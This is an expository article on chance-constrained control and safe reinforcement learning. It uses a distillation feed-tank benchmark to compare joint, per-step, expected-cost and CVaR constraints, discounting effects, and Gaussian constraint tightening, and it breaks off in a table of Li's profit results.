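# Chance constraints in safe reinforcement learning and in stochastic optimal control

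## Control under random disturbances, and the two ways of stating the problem

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Designers of control systems use one when random events can push a system out of its safe range whatever the controller does. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) lists air-traffic control, self-driving cars and medicine as fields that demand safety certificates, and points out that the safety of a random system can be guaranteed only up to some probability. The designer therefore picks an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and looks for the controller that performs best among those that keep the probability of failure at or below δ.

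Two research communities work on this problem. Stochastic optimal control is the branch of engineering mathematics that computes a controller from equations for the system and a probability distribution for its random inputs. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, on the real system or on a simulator. The two fields use different terms and symbols for the same mathematical problem. Researchers have used both approaches to solve the control problem for a feed tank, a buffer vessel that smooths out the irregular supply to a distillation column.

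### States, actions and disturbances

The state x(t) is a list of numbers that describes the system at time step t. For the feed tank, in its simplest version, it is one number, the liquid level. At each step the controller picks an action u(t), which for the tank is the rate of outflow to the column. A disturbance w(t) then enters: a random input that the controller does not choose, here the inflow from the plants upstream. The dynamics f combine the three into the next state:

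x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Each step incurs a cost c(x(t), u(t)), and the run ends after N steps, where N is called the horizon. Some problems add a cost q(x(N)) for the final state.

A policy π is the rule by which the controller selects its actions. It may be simple or elaborate. A Markov policy uses only the current state, whereas a history-dependent policy may use every state and action so far. A deterministic policy returns one action; a randomised policy returns a probability distribution from which the controller draws. Without any safety requirement, the problem is to find the policy that minimises the expected total cost:

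minimise over π: E[ c(x(0), u(0)) + … + c(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + q(x(N)) ]

For tasks with no natural end, one usually multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, keeps the sum finite. The tank runs for a fixed number of steps, so γ can be 1. Most reinforcement learning papers maximise a reward, which is the negative of this cost.

### From equations to transition probabilities

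Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions and costs as above, but in place of f and w it has transition probabilities: for each state x and action u, a distribution over the next state. The two descriptions connect in one line. The probability that the next state falls in a set B is the probability that the disturbance takes a value which sends it there:

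P(x(t+1) ∈ B | x, u) = P(f(x, u, w(t)) ∈ B)

At the tank's first step, the level is 0.4, the controller lets out 0.8, and the inflow is Gaussian with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.05. The level rises by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow, so the next level is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.005. That distribution is the MDP's transition probability for this state and action.

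Conversely, any transition probabilities can be reproduced by a function f and a disturbance w with a fixed distribution, independent of state and action. *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems* (2026) cites the functional representation lemma for this. When the state is a single number, w can be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and f can return the w-quantile of the next-state distribution. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) treats the equivalence of the two models as well known, at least in the risk-neutral setting, where the objective is an expected cost.

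In an MDP, the next state may depend on the past only through the current state and action, a condition the tank may not meet. The condition holds if the disturbances are independent from one step to the next, as *Data-Driven Stochastic Optimal Control Using Kernel Gradients* (2022) assumes. It still holds if the distribution of w(t) varies with the current state and action, which *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016) allows. It fails if today's disturbance helps predict tomorrow's and the state does not include that information. The standard remedy, as *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) describes it, is to enlarge the state until it includes everything relevant and the remaining disturbance is independent over time.

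The real difference between the fields is what the designer knows. An engineer can derive the transition distribution from first principles, with some assumption about the noise, or estimate it by interacting with the system. *Real-Time Stochastic Predictive Control for Hybrid Vehicle Energy Management* (2018) mentions both methods. Sometimes only estimation is possible. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a radio transmitter whose channels have unknown reliability. The transmitter therefore cannot compute its average queue length or power consumption under a given policy, and has to learn from experience.

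The boundary is not sharp. In *Reticulating Splines*, lecture notes on simulation-based control, Ben Recht argues that reinforcement learning for robotics is still optimal control, except that a simulator now computes the equations of motion that people used to write down. He also traces simulation-based optimisation back to Arthur Bryson's gradient method of 1962. A designer with a good simulator knows the dynamics in the sense that any number of samples is available, but may have no formula to analyse.

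### Open-loop and closed-loop control

Under open-loop control, the designer fixes all the actions before the run begins. For a 16-step tank problem, the result is a list of 16 outflow rates, which the operator applies regardless of the level. Under closed-loop control, the action depends on the measured state, so the result is a function that gives the outflow rate for each step and level. An open-loop plan is a special case of a closed-loop policy in which the actions don't depend on the measurements. The best closed-loop policy therefore performs at least as well as the best open-loop plan, provided that the measurements are available and the designer can find that policy. The designer may not find it, because searching over functions is much harder than searching over 16 numbers.

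An open-loop problem fits into the MDP framework only if the state is chosen carefully. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, show how to do this for the tank. Although an open-loop controller does not observe the level, the time t alone is not a sufficient state, because the risk of overflow at step t depends on the controller's earlier actions. If it has kept the outlet shut since the start, for example, the tank is probably close to full. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore define the open-loop state as the time together with all past actions, (t, u(t−1), …, u(0)), which at the last step means 15 past actions. The closed-loop state is just (t, y(t)), where y(t) is the level.

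### The chance constraint

Chance constraints come from operations research. In the 1950s Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds were building a planning model for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil to meet demand that depended on the weather. Their 1958 paper, *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, lists storage limits and the need to keep minimum supplies on hand among the complications. Charnes and Cooper named the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959).

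Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall how the idea came about. The first model was a game against nature, in which the planner prepares for the worst weather that nature could choose. This credited the weather with "clairvoyant malevolence", which did not seem right. There was a practical difficulty too. The company's policy was to meet all demand, yet some winters would produce demand that it could not possibly meet, and the investigators found that this had already happened several times. What the planners needed was a rule that would hold almost always. They got it by giving the weather a probability distribution and requiring the policy to succeed with at least a set probability:

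P( h(z, b) ≥ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here b stands for the random quantities, z for the decision and h for the condition, such as supply minus demand. The planner minimises an expected cost subject to this constraint. The limit may apply to each of several conditions separately (an individual chance constraint) or to all of them at once (a joint chance constraint).

Charnes and colleagues let the decision z be a function of what the planner has observed, and classify problems by how much information that function may use. Constant rules, which they call zero-order, correspond to open-loop control. In multi-period rules, the decision for a period may depend on the random events of earlier periods, much as in closed-loop control. They also consider rules that depend on future events. No one can operate such a rule, but it bounds the achievable cost and shows what better information would be worth. Chance-constrained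 programming thus included feedback well before anyone connected it with reinforcement learning.

In a control problem the condition is usually that the state stay within a safe set S throughout the run. With δ for the admissible violation probability, the problem that Schmid and colleagues study reads:

minimise over π: E[ total cost ]

subject to: P( x(t) ∈ S for all t = 0, …, N ) ≥ 1 − δ

### The constrained Markov decision process

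The other formulation adds constraints to an MDP directly. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) every step incurs several costs at once, and the controller minimises the expected total of one while it keeps the expected totals of the others under fixed budgets:

minimise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(x(t), u(t)) ]

subject to: E[ Σₜ γᵗ dᵢ(x(t), u(t)) ] ≤ βᵢ for i = 1, …, M

The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which gives a unified treatment of a single controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput. Much of the early demand came from communication networks, whose operators wanted to carry as much traffic as possible without letting delays grow too long. The formulation is older than the book; Feinberg and Shwartz analysed the discounted version in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996).

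The constraints change which policies are worth considering. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), which takes several of its results from Altman's book, defines the constrained problem over all policies, including those that use the full history and those that randomise. There may also be no policy that satisfies the constraints.

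A CMDP limits an expectation, while a chance constraint limits a probability. Geibel and Wysotzki connect the two by changing the process. They treat every violation of the limits as an error state, charge a cost of 1 when the system first enters one, and end the run there. The total cost of a run is then 1 if a violation occurred and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is the probability of a violation. With no discounting, a budget of δ on the expected total is equivalent to a chance constraint at level 1 − δ. More recently, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* defines a CMDP more broadly, as an MDP with rewards and costs, a general cost criterion and a budget, which allows a limit on a probability to enter as the criterion.

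### The feed tank

A distillation column separates a mixture of two substances, and it runs best on a steady feed. The supply from upstream is not steady, so the plant collects it in a tank and controls the outflow. An earlier study, by a group that included Wendt and Wozny (2001), had looked for the feed rate, heat supply and reflux rate that would save energy while respecting probabilistic limits on the tank level. Li, Wendt and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal operation of distillation processes under uncertain inflows*, posed the version that became a test case for both fields, and Geibel and Wysotzki restated it for reinforcement learning. In its simple form only the level matters:

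y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.1 · (w(t) − u(t))

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of steps, N | 16 |
| Starting level, y(0) | 0.4 |
| Permitted level | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Target outflow | 0.8 |
| Permitted outflow | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| Cost per step | (u(t) − 0.8)² |
| Standard deviation of each inflow | 0.05 |
| Correlation between the inflows at steps i and j | 1 − 0.05·\|i − j\| |

The inflows are jointly Gaussian, and their means start high, fall and then recover. The mean is 1.8 at steps 0 and 1, 1.5 at steps 2 and 3, 0.7 at steps 4 and 5, 0.5 at step 6 and 0.3 at step 7. It stays at 0.2 from step 8 to step 12, then rises to 0.6 at step 13 and 1.2 at steps 14 and 15. The chance constraint is joint over the whole run:

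P( 0.25 ≤ y(t) ≤ 0.75 for all t = 1, …, 16 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The user supplies δ. Most of the figures in the table come from Li and colleagues, but Geibel and Wysotzki chose the outflow range after preliminary experiments and divided it into 21 discrete values. Li and colleagues look for an open-loop plan, whose cost is a fixed number because it depends only on the chosen outflows. Randomness enters only through the constraint. With a closed-loop policy, the outflows depend on the random level, so the cost is also random and the controller minimises its expectation.

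The mean inflows average exactly 0.8, the target outflow. If every inflow equalled its mean, the operator could hold the outflow at 0.8 throughout, at zero cost. The level would rise to 0.74 after four steps, fall to 0.32 after fourteen and finish at 0.40, staying within the limits. But 0.74 is close to the upper limit, and with the stated randomness the level after four steps has a standard deviation of about 0.019. The constant plan therefore breaks the upper limit at that step in about 30% of runs, and it breaks the lower limit after fourteen steps in about 13%. To satisfy a δ of 0.1 or 0.2, the values in the published comparison, the controller must deviate from the target outflow, and the problem is to decide when and by how much.

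The correlation makes this worse than you would expect from the small standard deviation. The correlation is 0.95 between neighbouring inflows and still 0.25 between the first and the last, so a run that starts with too much inflow tends to continue that way, and the errors accumulate in the tank. Under a fixed plan, the final level has a standard deviation of about 0.069, compared with 0.02 if the inflows were independent.

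The same correlation is useful to a controller with feedback, because knowing the latest inflow reduces the standard deviation of the next one from 0.05 to about 0.016. The level alone does not contain this information, so the state (t, y(t)) does not quite satisfy the Markov condition. Adding the latest inflow to the state would nearly satisfy it, but under this correlation rule earlier inflows still carry a little extra information. A controller that records past levels and outflows can recover every past inflow from the level equation, but this requires a much larger state. Geibel and Wysotzki use (t, y(t)) for their main version and also try a state that includes the levels at the two preceding steps.

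The harder version adds the composition of the liquid. Two separate streams now feed the tank, with inflow rates w₁ and w₂ whose sum has the distribution above, and each brings its own concentration of substance 1, k₁ and k₂. The concentration c₁ in the tank follows

c₁(t+1) = c₁(t) + (0.1 / y(t)) · [ w₁(t)·(k₁(t) − c₁(t)) + w₂(t)·(k₂(t) − c₁(t)) ]

This equation is nonlinear because it divides by the level and multiplies flow rates by concentrations. The outflow does not appear in it because the liquid that leaves the tank has the same composition as the liquid that stays. The controller can influence the concentration only through the level, since inflow changes the concentration more slowly in a fuller tank.

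The concentration of substance 1 starts at 0.2 and has to stay between 0.1 and 0.4. The concentration of substance 2 starts at 0.8 and has to stay between 0.6 and 0.9. The two concentrations always add up to 1, so the second pair of limits is equivalent to the first. The chance constraint covers the level and the concentrations together.

Geibel and Wysotzki also drop the Gaussian assumption for the incoming concentrations. At the start of each run, the concentrations are shifted, with equal probability, to centre either 0.04 above or 0.04 below a mean that varies over the 16 steps. Their standard deviation around that centre is 0.05. Geibel and Wysotzki reason that the upstream plants tend to run high or low together, depending on the hour or the day of the week. The two cases overlap heavily at any single step, but the shift lasts for the whole run. A controller that observes only the time,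 the level and the current concentrations does not directly observe which case applies.

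## Writing a safety requirement as a probability constraint

A requirement that the feed tank stay within its limits "90% of the time" is too ambiguous to serve as a constraint. It could apply to each time step or to the whole run, and it doesn't specify whether a long violation is worse than a short one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common formulations and note that researchers have paid little attention to how they relate. Four requirements are especially easy to confuse, and a controller that satisfies one can fail another badly.

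### Risk per step and risk per run

An individual chance constraint limits the risk at each time step separately:

P( x(t) ∈ S ) ≥ 1 − δ for each t = 0, …, N

The joint chance constraint instead requires the whole run to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same δ it is stricter, and how much stricter depends on how violations are distributed across runs. For example, a system with a violation risk of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps satisfies the individual constraint with δ = 0.001. If the steps are independent, the probability of a run with no violation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so about 63% of runs contain at least one violation. If one run in a thousand violates the limits at every step and the others never do, the risk per run is 0.1%. If every run violates them exactly once, at a random step, it is 100%.

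The tank lies between these extremes. With the outflow fixed at 0.8, the largest risk at any single step is 30%, at step 4, but the risk for the whole run is about 43%. Almost every run in which the level goes too high is too high at step 4, and almost every run in which it goes too low is too low at step 14, where the risk is 13%. Hardly any run does both, so the risk for the whole run is close to the sum of these two risks.

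The term "individual constraint" has two meanings in the control literature. Schmid and colleagues use it for a bound on the risk at every step, which can be calculated before the run starts. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, use it for a bound on the risk at the next step given the state just measured. The second is stronger. If the next-step risk is at most δ from every safe state that the system reaches, a run of N steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴺ. In the example with 1,000 steps, the probability of failure is then at most 63%, which rules out the system in which every run fails. Designers also use individual constraints to enforce a joint one, by dividing the total allowed risk among the steps with Boole's inequality.

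### Limits on accumulated cost

The usual CMDP constraint, which keeps the expected total of a constraint cost d within a budget β, limits only an average. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose total energy use has to stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. A limit on expected energy use is a poor fit for this. If consumption varies symmetrically around the battery's capacity, the average trip satisfies the limit and half of all trips end at the roadside. The driver needs a limit on the probability that the total exceeds the budget:

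P( Σₜ d(x(t), u(t)) > β ) ≤ δ

The joint chance constraint is the special case in which d is 1 at every step outside the safe set and 0 otherwise, and the budget β is 0. The total then exceeds the budget exactly when a violation occurs.

Two hypothetical policies show how much the requirements can differ. Under policy A, 1% of episodes contain ten violating steps. Under policy B, 10% of episodes contain one violating step. All other episodes under both policies contain none.

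| Quantity | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of violating steps | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of any violation | 1% | 10% |
| Probability of more than five violating steps | 1% | 0% |
| Average number in the worst 1% of episodes | 10 | 1 |

A limit of 0.1 on the average allows both policies. A joint chance constraint with δ = 0.05 allows only A, while a requirement that at most 0.5% of episodes have more than five violating steps allows only B. A is the better policy if a single overflow shuts down the plant, but B may be better if the damage grows with the time spent outside the limits.

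A constraint on an average can still serve as a cautious substitute for a joint constraint. Any run with a violation has at least one violating step, so the expected number of violating steps, without discounting, is never smaller than the probability of a violation. Wachi and colleagues use this to prove that keeping the expected number at or below δ guarantees the joint constraint at level 1 − δ. The substitute can be stricter than the designer intended. In the tank with constant outflow, the expected number of violating steps is about 0.94, more than twice the true risk of 0.43, because a level that is too high tends to stay too high for several steps.

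Researchers have studied expected-cost constraints far more than joint chance constraints. The survey's table of representative algorithms has more than twenty entries for expected-cost constraints and four for joint chance constraints. The expected cost has the same mathematical form as the objective, so algorithms that optimise the objective can also evaluate the expected cost.

### Conditional value-at-risk

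A limit on the probability of exceeding a budget does not limit how far a run can exceed it. Suppose the budget is 10, δ is 0.05, and 96% of runs cost 5. The constraint holds whether the remaining 4% cost 11 each or 1,000 each.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, describe the requirement in terms from finance. Let Z be the total constraint cost of a run. The value-at-risk is the smallest number z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − δ, and P(Z > β) ≤ δ holds exactly when the value-at-risk is at most β. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction δ of runs, which one can calculate as

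CVaR(Z) = min over ν: ν + (1/δ) · E[ max(Z − ν, 0) ]

The minimising ν is the value-at-risk. In the example, the worst 5% of runs are the high-cost 4% plus another 1% that cost 5. Their average cost is 9.8 if the high-cost runs cost 11 and 801 if they cost 1,000, so only the first system meets a CVaR limit of 10. CVaR is never below the value-at-risk, so any policy that keeps CVaR within the budget also keeps the probability of exceeding the budget at or below δ. The later discussion of learning methods covers algorithms for both kinds of limit.

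CVaR is useful only if the cost can take more than two values. If Z is 1 for a run with a violation and 0 otherwise, and the violation probability p is at most δ, then CVaR is p/δ, so limiting CVaR amounts to choosing a smaller δ. Chow and colleagues accordingly consider value-at-risk particularly useful where failure is well defined, as when a robot hits an obstacle.

### Charging for the first violation only

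Geibel and Wysotzki's translation of a joint constraint into a CMDP constraint is exact because a run pays for its first violation and for no later one. In their Proposition 4.1, they enforce this with an extra state from which there is no return. The system moves there after an error state or at the normal end of the run, and only the move from an error state costs anything. The total D of these costs is therefore 0 or 1, and its expectation is the violation probability:

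E[D] = P( x(t) ∉ S for some t )

The cost applies when a run leaves an error state rather than when it enters one, so the formula also gives the correct risk of 1 for a run that starts in an error state.

A simpler approach is to replace the constraint with a large penalty for errors in the objective. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer would not know how large the remaining risk is. The controller would minimise the expected operating cost plus the penalty times the violation probability, so the resulting risk depends on how much the operating cost rises in that system when the risk is reduced. A penalty of 100 might give a risk of 2% on one tank and 20% on another. To reach a given δ, the designer has to adjust the penalty until the measured risk matches it. Many of the methods in later sections make this adjustment systematically, and the adjusted penalty is the Lagrange multiplier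 λ.

### What discounting does to a risk limit

The identity E[D] = P(violation) holds only if the discount factor on the constraint cost is exactly 1. Reinforcement learning algorithms often apply γ < 1 to every cost, partly for convenience. Wachi and colleagues point out that if both costs have the same discount factor, the operating cost plus λ times the constraint cost is an ordinary discounted cost, which standard algorithms can handle.

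Discounting changes the requirement, however. Let τ be the time of the first violation. A violation now counts as γ^τ instead of 1, and the constraint becomes E[γ^τ] ≤ δ, where runs without a violation contribute 0. With γ = 0.99, the weight at step 100 is 0.366, so a 10% risk of a first violation at that step counts as 3.7%. By step 300 the weight is 0.049, so a policy that is certain to have its first violation at that step still satisfies a discounted limit of δ = 0.05.

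Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, identify what the discounted constraint does guarantee. It limits a weighted average of the joint risks over all possible horizons:

(1 − γ) · Σₕ γʰ · P( x(0), …, x(h) ∈ S ) ≥ 1 − δ

If a run has a 1 − γ chance of ending after every step, the weight (1 − γ)γʰ is the probability that it ends at step h. So the discounted limit is a true joint limit for a task of random length. For γ = 0.99, half of the weight goes to horizons of 68 steps or fewer. This would suit a machine that has a 1% chance of being switched off at each step, but not a tank with a fixed schedule, where an overflow late in the run is as harmful as an early one. Chow and colleagues use γ = 1 in their chance-constrained problem for the same reason, although they discount in the CVaR problem, which they associate with finance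 and marketing.

Some designers discount anyway because training works better. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report this from experiments in which they trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They also calculate how much the guarantee loosens. Their constraint charges for every violating step and scales the budget to match the discounted weights:

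E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{x(t) ∉ S} ] ≤ δ · (1/(N+1)) · Σₜ γᵗ

Here 1{·} is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and both sums run from t = 0 to N. With γ = 1, the constraint guarantees a joint risk of at most δ. With γ < 1, it guarantees only κδ, where

κ = (1/(N+1)) · Σₜ γ⁻ᵗ

The factor κ is the average weight divided by the weight of the last step. It describes the worst case, in which all the risk falls on the last step, where the weight is lowest. For δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, discounting raises the guaranteed limit only slightly over the tank's 16 steps, to 0.109, but over 100 steps the limit rises to 0.172. Over 1,000 steps, κ exceeds 2,000, so the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing. Dividing the budget by κ restores the original limit but makes the constraint extremely strict for long runs.

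### Adding a record of past violations to the state

Ending the run at the first violation also ends the operating costs, so the controller avoids any costs it would have incurred afterwards. For the tank, this saves at most 0.0625 per remaining step, the cost of the most extreme outflow. In the original chance-constrained problem, the run and its costs continue after a violation. An exact translation therefore has to let the system continue while penalizing only the first violation. The current level is not enough to identify that violation, because a level of 0.77 may be the first violation or the fifth.

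The remedy is state augmentation: the designer adds variables to the state that record what matters about the past. Cordiano and colleagues add three. The flag ξ(t) is 1 as long as every state so far has been safe. The flag ψ(t) is 1 only at the step of the first violation. The number φ(t) stores the current discount factor. They follow the rules

ξ(t+1) = ξ(t) · 1{x(t+1) ∈ S}

ψ(t+1) = ξ(t) − ξ(t+1)

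φ(t+1) = γ · φ(t)

If the starting state is safe, the initial values are ξ = 1, ψ = 0 and φ = 1. The table shows a hypothetical period of tank operation with γ = 0.99, in which the level rises above its upper limit of 0.75 twice.

| Step | Level | Safe so far, ξ | First violation now, ψ | Stored discount, φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0 | 1 | 0.980 |
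| 3 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0.961 |

Adding up ψ over a run gives the translation. Each ψ is the difference between two neighbouring values of ξ, so the intermediate values cancel and the sum up to step N is 1 − ξ(N). This is 1 if any violation has occurred and 0 otherwise. Taking expectations:

E[ Σₜ ψ(t) ] = P( x(t) ∉ S for some t )

The constraint E[Σψ] ≤ δ is therefore equivalent to the joint chance constraint, but written as a sum of costs that depend only on the augmented state. The first violation can happen at only one step, so its probabilities at each step add up to the probability of any violation, even over an infinite horizon.

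The objective is discounted but the constraint is not, so operating costs count for less over time while a violation always counts in full. The best action in a given state may therefore depend on how much time has passed. Storing the discount φ in the state also lets a rule that uses only the augmented state account for elapsed time, and the objective becomes the sum of φ(t)·c(x(t), u(t)).

For a finite horizon, Schmid and colleagues need only the flag ξ, which they read at the last step, requiring E[ξ(N)] ≥ 1 − δ. An infinite run has no last step, so Cordiano and colleagues introduce ψ. In either case, the flags add little to the state. Together they can take only three of their four combinations, since a state cannot be both "safe so far" and a first violation, whereas a full record of past levels would grow with every step.

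A limit on accumulated cost needs a different record. Chow and colleagues cite a result that, under a CVaR constraint, an optimal policy can base its action on the time, the current state and the discounted constraint cost accumulated so far, without the rest of the history. Wachi and colleagues describe an equivalent variable, the remaining budget e(t), for the strictest case, in which the total must stay within β with probability 1:

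e(t+1) = ( e(t) − d(x(t), u(t)) ) / γ, with e(0) = β

Dividing by γ converts the remaining budget to its value at the next step. If constraint costs are never negative, their total stays within the budget exactly when e(t) never falls below zero.

The flags also show an awkward property of joint constraints. Once ξ has dropped to 0, further violations add nothing to the risk, so the optimal controller ignores safety for the rest of the run. If the tank overflows at step 4, the controller can return to an outflow of 0.8 regardless of what happens to the level. Cordiano and colleagues treat this as a logical consequence of the constraint and use it to simplify the computation. Schmid and colleagues call the resulting policies "controversial" for many applications. They are also concerned about behaviour before the first violation, because an optimal policy may choose actions that are likely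 to violate the limits if all safe actions perform poorly on the control objective. Both behaviours follow from the requirement, so a better algorithm would not remove them. A designer who cares about later violations has to change the requirement, for example by limiting the expected number of violating steps, which a CMDP can include as another constraint.

### When the run has no end

If a plant has no planned end of operation, the designer might want the joint constraint to hold forever. Schmid and colleagues note that the probability of this is zero under mild assumptions. Suppose that from every safe state, whatever the action, the system leaves the safe set at the next step with probability at least p > 0. The probability of surviving N steps is then at most (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. It tends to zero as N grows, so no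 δ below 1 is achievable over an infinite horizon. Independent Gaussian disturbances of constant variance, added to the state, meet this condition in any bounded safe set because a Gaussian variable has no largest value.

This is one reason designers of long-running systems often limit the risk per step instead. A bound on the discounted risk also remains achievable, but it guarantees little. With a constant risk of 0.001 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted risk E[γ^τ] is 0.09, even though every run eventually violates the limits.

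For the joint constraint to hold over an infinite horizon, the probabilities of a first violation at step 1, step 2 and so on must add up to at most δ. They therefore have to shrink towards zero, and fast enough for the sum to stay small. Bounded disturbances are the usual assumption: if the controller can counteract even the largest of them, it can keep the system in the safe set with certainty. Cordiano and colleagues show that boundedness is not necessary. Their argument uses mean-square stability, which means that some policy makes the expected squared distance from a target state, placed at the origin, shrink geometrically:

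E[ ‖x(t)‖² ] ≤ C · ρᵗ · ‖x(0)‖², with C ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1

If the origin lies inside the safe set and not on its edge, every unsafe state is at least some minimum distance away, so that ‖x‖² ≥ a for some a > 0. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity reaches the value a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Hence

P( x(t) ∉ S ) ≤ P( ‖x(t)‖² ≥ a ) ≤ C · ρᵗ · ‖x(0)‖² / a

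The probability of a first violation at step t cannot be larger than this. Adding up the geometric series over all t bounds the total risk, and the joint constraint holds if

C · ‖x(0)‖² / ( a · (1 − ρ) ) ≤ δ

For example, suppose a system has one state variable that evolves as x(t+1) = w(t)·x(t), where the w(t) are independent and Gaussian with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.3, and the safe set is all x between −1 and 1. The disturbance is unbounded, but the mean of w² is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, so the expected square of x shrinks by a tenth at each step. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and a = 1, the condition for δ = 0.1 is x(0)² ≤ 0.01. If the system starts within 0.1 of the origin, its risk of ever leaving the safe set is therefore at most 10%. The true risk is probably well below 10%, because the bound adds up the risks of all steps and Markov's inequality is loose.

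The example works because the disturbance multiplies the state and fades as the state approaches the origin. Cordiano and colleagues name one other suitable case, added disturbances whose variance decays over time. Neither case covers a feed tank whose Gaussian inflow keeps the same variance year after year, so a joint constraint on that tank makes sense only over a stated period, such as the 16 steps of the published problem. Cordiano and colleagues also don't test unbounded disturbances in their own experiment, in which a vehicle steers around an obstacle with δ = 0.1, because they cut off the Gaussian disturbances at 0.3 in each direction.

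## Computing the controller when the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian

Checking a chance constraint for a candidate plan normally requires integrating a probability distribution or simulating many runs. When the dynamics are linear and the disturbances are Gaussian, a chance constraint on one quantity at one time step becomes an ordinary limit on that quantity's mean, which can be checked without integration or simulation. A joint constraint does not simplify as far, and the methods in this section differ mainly in how they handle joint constraints. The simple version of the feed tank, in which only the level matters, has linear dynamics and Gaussian disturbances.

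### From a probability to a limit on the mean

In a linear system the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and the disturbance:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

A and B are fixed matrices. If the starting state is known and the designer fixes the actions in advance, every later state is a known value plus a weighted sum of disturbances. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the level y(t) is Gaussian, with mean m(t) and standard deviation s(t).

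Suppose the level may exceed its upper limit at step t with probability at most δᵢ. Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δᵢ: 1.28 for 10%, 1.645 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. Since (y(t) − m(t))/s(t) is a standard normal variable, the following two conditions are equivalent:

P( y(t) > 0.75 ) ≤ δᵢ

m(t) + z·s(t) ≤ 0.75

The second condition contains no probability. The designer plans the mean level against a limit z·s(t) below the real one, which engineers call constraint tightening or back-off. For the lower limit, the condition is m(t) − z·s(t) ≥ 0.25. *On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (Cinquemani, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) proves the general version, for any linear limit on the states and actions of a run. For a single limit the conversion is exact, so the tightened problem is no more cautious than the original.

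The tank's standard deviations follow from the inflow data. Under a fixed plan, the error in the level is 0.1 times the sum of all inflow errors so far, and adding up their variances and covariances gives

s(t) = 0.005 · √( t² − t·(t² − 1)/60 )

This is 0.019 at step 4, 0.061 at step 14 and 0.069 at step 16. The square root would be √t if the inflows were independent and t if they were perfectly correlated. The tank is much closer to the perfectly correlated case.

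Because the outflows do not appear in this formula, under an open-loop plan the designer can calculate every z·s(t) before choosing any outflow. The tightened limits are then linear in the outflows and the cost is quadratic, so the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly and reliably.

### Dividing the allowed risk among the limits

The tank's constraint is joint over 16 steps with two limits each, so it contains 32 one-sided limits. Boole's inequality reduces it to individual constraints. For any events A₁, …, Aₘ,

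P( at least one Aᵢ occurs ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₘ)

The probability of violating at least one limit is at most the sum of the probabilities of violating each limit, because a run that violates k ≥ 1 limits counts once in the first quantity and k times in the sum. So if the designer chooses shares δᵢ that add up to δ and keeps the probability of violating limit i at or below δᵢ, the joint constraint holds, however the disturbances are correlated.

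The simplest choice is an equal split. With δ = 0.1 and 32 limits, each share is about 0.31% and z is 2.73. The quantile grows slowly as the share shrinks: a share 32 times smaller roughly doubles z, from 1.28 to 2.73. But an equal split gives as much risk to a limit that the level never approaches as to one that it almost touches. Risk allocation avoids this by treating the shares as variables and optimising them together with the plan. For an open-loop plan this problem is still convex if no share exceeds one half. (In a convex problem, any plan that small changes cannot improve is the best plan overall.)

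*Chance Constrained Process Optimization and Control under Uncertainty* (Li, 2008) illustrates the effect with a small production example. Two products share two raw materials, whose supplies average 300 and 400 kg per hour, with standard deviations of 10 and 20. Product 1 needs one kilogram of each material and earns €100. Product 2 needs one kilogram of the first and two of the second, and earns €150. If the supplies always equalled their averages, the best plan would earn €35,000 per hour. Li requires both supplies to suffice with probability 90%. Splitting the allowed 10% risk of a shortage equally, with 5% for each material, gives a profit of about €32,530 per hour.

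Li's optimal profits depend on how the two supplies are correlated:

| Correlation between the supplies | Profit per hour |
|---|---|
| −0.99 | €32,584 |
| 0 | €32,600 |
| 0.7 | €32,739 |
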